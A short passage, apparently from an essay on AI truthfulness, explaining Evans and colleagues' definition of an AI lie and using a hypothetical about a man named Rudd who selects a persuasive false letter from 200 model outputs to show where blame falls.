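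Evans and colleagues also redefine a lie for AI as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Pretraining selects for probable text, which benefits no speaker in particular, so without further selection a base model doesn't lie in this sense either. But suppose Rudd generates 200 letters, tries each on a few people and keeps the one that earns the most. He has then selected a falsehood for his own benefit. Evans and colleagues would divide the blame for a negligent falsehood between developers who built a system that wasn't robustly truthful and the people who instructed it to say something false. Nearly all the blame for this letter falls on Rudd.
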